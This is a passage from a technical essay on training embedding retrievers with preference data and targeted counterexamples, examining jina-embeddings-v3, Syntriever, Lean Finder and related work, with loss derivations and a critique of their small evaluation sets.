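$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}+e^{s(q,d^-)/\tau}}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\frac{s(q,d^+)-s(q,d^-)}{\tau}\right)$$

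Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the similarity divided by the temperature as the reward. At a temperature of 0.05, if the preferred text scores 0.8 and the rejected one 0.7, the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 88%.

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, use the same parallel in the opposite direction, to train language models. They treat a language model as a retriever that picks a response from all possible responses, and a reward model, which reads the prompt and response together, as a reranker. From different assumptions about how rewards determine preferences, they derive a pairwise preference loss, a contrastive loss with several negatives and two losses for whole ranked lists. Rejected responses serve as hard negatives. They range in difficulty from unrelated responses to wrong responses to which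 the model assigns high probability.

Their method improved language models by an average of 38.9% on one benchmark and 13.7% on another, but these results don't cover retrievers. The parallel implies that a developer can train a retriever on preferences without changing the loss, by using preferred texts as positives and rejected texts as negatives. Any special benefit then has to come from what the preferences contain.

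### How Jina AI targeted each failure

Sturua and colleagues first filtered the training data for jina-embeddings-v3, before introducing any counterexamples. The model initially learned from more than a billion pairs of related texts, with only in-batch negatives. The filter removed pairs with at least 80% word overlap. For "When was the Eiffel Tower built?", it would remove "The Eiffel Tower was built in 1889", which contains five of the question's six words, but keep "Eiffel's iron tower was finished in 1889", which contains three. Both answers are correct, but a model can match the question to the first one just by comparing words.

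The researchers then froze the model and trained two retrieval adapters (small sets of additional weights), one for queries and one for passages. To train them, they prompted a language model to generate examples of the first three failures. Each example has a query, a preferred answer and seven negatives. For the query "Where did Sofia Albert study?", an example might pair "Sofia Albert took her degree in Vienna" with negatives such as "Albert Stone studied in Leeds".

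This design avoids the problem that Zhang and colleagues found with machine-written negatives. The preferred answer also comes from a language model, so it can't be identified by its origin.

For low-quality documents, the researchers used two datasets from the OpenAssistant project, with several answers to each question and quality scores from 0 to 1 based on human judgements. The best answer became the positive. Any answer that scored at least 0.3 lower became a negative, and answers to other questions brought the number of negatives up to seven. The table applies these rules to an invented question with four answers.

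| Quality score | Distance from the best | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | Positive |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | Not used |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Negative |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | Negative |

Five unrelated answers would complete this example, but they would add little to the loss because they are easy to reject. The conversion also discards some of the raters' judgments. It treats the answers at 0.5 and 0.2 as equally wrong, and it still takes a positive from a question whose best answer scored only 0.4. The gap of 0.3 does at least keep the model from learning to reject an answer that is nearly as good as the best.

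As with hard negatives, the model can learn any property that separates preferred answers from rejected ones. If raters tended to prefer longer answers, the adapters could learn to favour length rather than quality. An assistant's poor answers may also differ from poor web pages. For example, a poor answer might be a confused paragraph about kettles, while a poor web page might read "Descale kettle: how to descale your kettle, kettle descaling tips", which was probably written to attract a search engine.

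### The scores before and after

Sturua and colleagues ran two evaluations. For the first, they picked failures from existing benchmarks such as HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Each case has a query, a relevant document and a less relevant document that retrievers often score higher. The table gives mean average precision in percent.

| Failure | jina-embeddings-v2 (English) | multilingual-e5-large | jina-embeddings-v3 before adapter training | jina-embeddings-v3 with retrieval adapters |
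|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface overlap | 16.67 | 46.97 | 46.97 | 62.12 |
| Names | 9.09 | 45.45 | 45.45 | 45.45 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 9.09 | 27.27 | 27.27 | 45.45 |
| Low-quality documents | 45.45 | 81.82 | 9.09 | 81.82 |

The second evaluation used a larger set of cases written by a language model. The researchers left out low-quality documents because, they say, language models learn from high-quality text and are not suited to producing bad text. The scores are nDCG at 10, in percent.

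| Failure | jina-embeddings-v2 (English) | multilingual-e5-large | jina-embeddings-v3 before adapter training | jina-embeddings-v3 with retrieval adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface overlap | 37.83 | 38.47 | 37.63 | 45.78 |
| Names | 93.84 | 95.17 | 93.04 | 98.78 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 46.14 | 46.57 | 45.91 | 47.62 |

Adapter training improved six of the seven scores. The seventh, for confused names in the hand-picked cases, did not change. The researchers warn that the hand-picked sets are small and that the synthetic cases may be too similar to the training data.

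### What eleven cases can show

The hand-picked sets are so small that readers can infer the number of cases from the scores. Every score for names, yes-or-no questions and low-quality documents is a multiple of one eleventh: 9.09% is 1/11, 27.27% is 3/11, 45.45% is 5/11 and 81.82% is 9/11. Sturua and colleagues state that most of the sets have fewer than ten examples, but the scores fit eleven cases better. The scores for surface overlap also fit eleven cases if some earned partial credit. For example, 46.97% is about 5.17 out of 11.

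The scoring method is also unclear. If the researchers had ranked only two documents per query, the right one would have come first or second and scored at least 0.5, so no average could be below 50%. Most of the averages are below 50%, so the researchers must have ranked more than two documents per query or given no credit for second place.

On eleven cases, successes on yes-or-no questions rose from three to five. If training had no effect, each case that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a net gain of two or more would happen by chance at least a quarter of the time. Successes on low-quality documents rose from one to nine, a gain that would happen by chance about 1% of the time at most. Measuring a success rate to within five percentage points would take about 400 cases.

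The choice of cases may also make the older model look worse. If Sturua and colleagues picked the test cases from the jina-embeddings-v2 errors behind their list of failures, that model was bound to score low, and a new model with different weaknesses would score higher without being better overall. Multilingual-e5-large is the more useful comparison. Oddly, its scores are identical to those of the partly trained jina-embeddings-v3 on three of the four failures. With so few cases, this could be chance, but it could also be a copying error.

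The synthetic test has more cases, but it adds little support for the hand-picked results on names and yes-or-no questions. On names, the partly trained model already scored 93%, even though it succeeded on only five of the eleven hand-picked cases. The synthetic names must be much easier to tell apart than the real ones, so the rise to 99% is weak evidence of how well the model would handle "Sofia Albert" in a real collection. On yes-or-no questions, the gain was only 1.7 points, although these cases probably resembled the training examples. If each query has one right document, a score of 47.6% falls between the scores a retriever would get by always ranking that document third and by always ranking it fourth.

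The evidence of improvement is most consistent for surface overlap. With the adapters, jina-embeddings-v3 scored 8 points higher on the synthetic test and 15 points higher on the hand-picked one, and beat multilingual-e5-large on both. The filter on overlapping pairs probably contributed little. The versions with and without adapters were both trained on filtered pairs, so the filter can't explain the difference between them. Before adapter training, jina-embeddings-v3 also did no better on the synthetic test than jina-embeddings-v2, which was trained without the filter.

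### Crediting the special data

Even if an improvement is real, the counterexamples and preference data may not have caused it. Before adapter training, jina-embeddings-v3 had trained only on pairs. The adapters then trained on MS MARCO and Natural Questions with hard negatives, and on other datasets with negatives that Sturua and colleagues mined using BM25 and the embedding model BGE-large. Comparing results before and after adapter training therefore measures the combined effect of ordinary retrieval training, the counterexamples and the preference data. The BM25 negatives alone should weaken a preference for shared words. Some of the hand-picked cases also come from Natural Questions, so the adapters had trained on questions of the same kind.

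The largest gain was on low-quality documents, but it is also the hardest to attribute to the preference data. Multilingual-e5-large, which was not trained on Jina AI's selection of OpenAssistant answers, also got nine of the eleven cases right. The partly trained jina-embeddings-v3 got only one right, compared with five for jina-embeddings-v2, so its adapters had an unusually low starting point. Ordinary relevance labels may have been enough to produce the recovery, since the relevance prior on MS MARCO already favours clean explanatory text over broken or commercial text.

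Touché 2020, the collection with the "Pass" arguments, is an outside test of whether the OpenAssistant data solved the problem. The finished jina-embeddings-v3 has an nDCG at 10 of 0.263 on it, compared with 0.273 for a later version of multilingual-e5-large and 0.367 for BM25. Touché's missing labels put neural retrievers at a disadvantage, so the gap to BM25 doesn't prove that the failure persists, but the scores also provide no evidence that the data fixed it.

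Sturua and colleagues' ablations vary the embedding length and the way the model distinguishes queries from passages, but not the special training examples. To measure the effect of those examples, they could train the adapters twice, once with all the data and once with the special examples replaced by the same number of ordinary ones. A third version, with the counterexamples but not the OpenAssistant answers, would separate the effects of the two kinds of special data. The test cases should come from a different language model, or preferably from people, so that a gain could not come from learning one model's style of counterexample.

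Jina AI's later work doesn't show whether this training corrects the four failures. Günther, Sturua and colleagues (2025), in *jina-embeddings-v4*, filtered their text pairs in the same way and used similar hard negatives. They evaluated search in many languages, long documents, images and program code, but didn't test for the four failures. The new model averaged 56.0 on English retrieval tasks, compared with 54.3 for jina-embeddings-v3, but it is more than six times as large, so the increase can't show whether the special data helped.

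In *jina-embeddings-v5-text*, Akram, Sturua and colleagues (2026) trained small models to reproduce the vectors of Qwen3-Embedding-4B. They then trained retrieval adapters with a contrastive loss, mined hard negatives and a continued penalty for departing from the larger model's vectors. They do not mention using preference data or examples aimed at the four failures in retrieval training. They did use synthetic documents to address a related weakness, hiding specific content in long, noisy texts and training the model to find it.

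A model trained to copy a larger model's vectors can also learn its shortcuts. Avigad and colleagues found, for example, that Qwen3-Embedding-4B, among other models, favours expected answers. The contrastive part of the training can correct this preference only if the hard negatives expose it.

### Preferences from a language model

In *Syntriever*, Kim and Baek (2025) tested preference training separately from synthetic data. They started with E5, an embedding model with about 125 million parameters, and trained it in two stages.

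In the first stage, GPT-4o wrote a set of simpler sub-questions, a relevant passage and a plausible but irrelevant passage for each training question. GPT-4o then checked the relevant passages. If one contained a false answer, the researchers reused it as a hard negative. This affected about 15% of the passages for HotpotQA, where the final score was 67.4 without the check and 70.2 with it.

In the second stage, the retriever fetched its top five passages for each question. GPT-4o compared all ten pairs and picked the passage in each pair that was more relevant to answering the question. These choices contain information that relevance labels lack, because they rank two passages even when both are relevant or neither is.

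The Bradley-Terry loss has a weakness here. It depends only on the difference between two scores, so a model can lower it by widening the gap while both passages fall below irrelevant ones. Kim and Baek therefore trained the model to put the preferred passage first, the rejected one second and the other passages in the batch below both. With *N* for the sum of the terms $e^{s/\tau}$ over those other passages, their loss is

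$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\left[\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+e^{s^-/\tau}+N}\cdot\frac{e^{s^-/\tau}}{e^{s^-/\tau}+N}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the preferred passage ranks above all the others. The second is the probability that the rejected passage ranks above the rest of the batch. Together they form a partial version of the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings. The table compares the two losses at a temperature of 0.05 for an invented example with one other passage.

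| | Preferred | Rejected | Irrelevant | Bradley-Terry loss | Partial Plackett-Luce loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an update | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.127 | 0.181 |
| After an update | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.018 | 6.32 |

The update now ranks the irrelevant passage first. The Bradley-Terry loss still falls, while the other loss rises sharply. The contrastive loss in jina-embeddings-v3 avoids most of this problem because its denominator also includes the answers to other questions in the batch. But it can still push a relevant rejected answer below an unrelated page, even though a user might want that answer ranked higher.

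Kim and Baek's results follow the same pattern. The table gives nDCG at 10 on a scale of 0 to 100. Each model was trained on the dataset it was tested on. NFCorpus is a collection of medical texts.

| Training | MS MARCO | HotpotQA | FiQA | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of E5 | 42.4 | 63.4 | 37.9 | 73.7 | 35.8 |
| With synthetic texts | 46.2 | 65.3 | 40.2 | 78.9 | 41.4 |
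| With preferences | 45.8 | 67.3 | 39.1 | 75.5 | 37.3 |
| With both | 50.3 | 70.2 | 41.9 | 80.5 | 43.3 |
| With both, Bradley-Terry loss | Not reported | Not reported | 35.7 | 79.8 | 36.1 |

On average, synthetic texts added 3.8 points, preferences 2.4 and the two together 6.6. Whether preferences helped depended on the loss. On FiQA and NFCorpus, the model trained on preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss scored about 5 points lower than the version without preference training. Kim and Baek suggest that many of the top five passages in these harder collections are only slightly relevant, so pushing one away can place it among unrelated text.

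These gains show that a language model's choices can improve average accuracy, but the preference format may not be the cause. A rejected passage from the retriever's top five is also a hard negative, and GPT-4o's choice is much like a corrected label. Thakur and colleagues got improvements from GPT-4o's corrections without asking it for preferences. A better judge helped in both studies. In Syntriever, the HotpotQA score dropped from 70.2 to 68.6 when GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-4o as the judge.

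A higher average also doesn't mean that a shortcut has weakened. Kim and Baek trained another version on MS MARCO and Natural Questions, then tested it on those two datasets and 13 others. It beat E5 on 11 of the 15 and lost on Touché 2020, ArguAna, SciFact and Climate-FEVER. The score on Touché 2020 was 19.9, compared with 28.3 for E5. All four losses involved arguments or claims, where a passage on the right topic may take the wrong side or no side. However, the model gained two points on FEVER, which also consists of claims. This version went through both stages, so either one could have caused the losses.

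GPT-4o judged only relevance, so its judgements didn't train the retriever to prefer better writing or more trustworthy sources. They can also teach the retriever shortcuts. For example, Hagström and colleagues found that when GPT-4o ranked passages for a bare claim, it appeared to prefer those that shared the claim's wording. A retriever trained on such preferences would learn to do the same.

### Votes from the people who search

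Users can supply preferences directly. In *Lean Finder*, Lu, Emond and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for mathlib, a library of more than 230,000 theorems written for the proof checker Lean. They first trained it with a contrastive loss on 1.4 million pairs of queries and formal statements. They then collected 1,154 preferences from votes on individual results and from blind comparisons with a rival search engine. Users made some of the comparisons and GPT-4o made the rest.

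To learn from the preferences, they adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models. If Δ is the preferred statement's score minus the rejected one's, and Δ₀ is the same difference in the model before preference training, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta-\Delta_0)\big)$$

The constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in Δ. At the start, Δ equals Δ₀, so every pair has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, whether or not the model already ranks it correctly. The Bradley-Terry loss would instead be larger for the pairs the model gets wrong. Because DPO compares only two texts at a time, Lu and colleagues kept the contrastive loss alongside it to prevent a large decline in general retrieval performance.

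Five participants then ranked the results of three systems for 128 real queries without knowing which system was which. Lean Finder received 139 first-place votes, compared with 70 for the rival engine and 71 for GPT-4o with web search. But the study compares complete systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the preference data, which makes up less than 0.1% of Lean Finder's training examples. Most of Lean Finder's lead could come from the 1.4 million pairs, which include queries written to imitate those of mathematicians.

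Votes are also limited in how well they can correct shortcuts, because people can vote only on results that the retriever has already ranked near the top. They can reject a misleading document but cannot point out a good one that the retriever missed. A person reading quickly may also approve a polished text without checking it.

### Rewarding usefulness instead of choice

A developer can also prefer whichever passage is more useful to the language model that reads it. *Aligning Dense Retrievers with LLM Utility via Distillation* (2026) trains a reward model to estimate this usefulness by reading the question and passage together, then trains the dense retriever to spread its scores over the candidates in the same proportions. One passage might get 60% of the weight, another 30% and a third 10%, differences that a single positive label would erase. The slow reward model is needed only during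 training, so search is no slower than before.

Usefulness is closer than relevance to what Sturua and colleagues meant by quality. In the experiment by Fayyaz and colleagues, GPT-4o answered far more questions correctly when given the buried evidence than when given the foil that the retrievers preferred. A reward based on correct answers would therefore favour the right document in many cases that retrievers get wrong. It works less well on questions that the language model can answer unaided, because a useless passage can then score as well as a useful one.

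*Aligning Web Query Generation with Ranking Objectives via Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses preferences earlier in the process, to train a model that writes search queries for existing web pages. The retriever learns from the resulting query-page pairs, not from the preferences. This may produce better queries, but it doesn't teach the retriever which of two relevant pages is better.

The most direct approach is to reward the search result itself. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) introduces RELER, which tries variations of an embedding, checks the ranking or final answer each produces, and trains the encoder towards the variations that did best. With fewer than 5,000 queries, it improved BGE-M3 and Qwen3-Embedding models more than supervised training on the same data did. If the reward is a ranking score based on relevance labels, the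 retriever can still learn shortcuts by exploiting any bias in those labels. A reward for correct answers avoids that problem, but it doesn't penalize retrieving a low-quality page if the language model answers correctly anyway.
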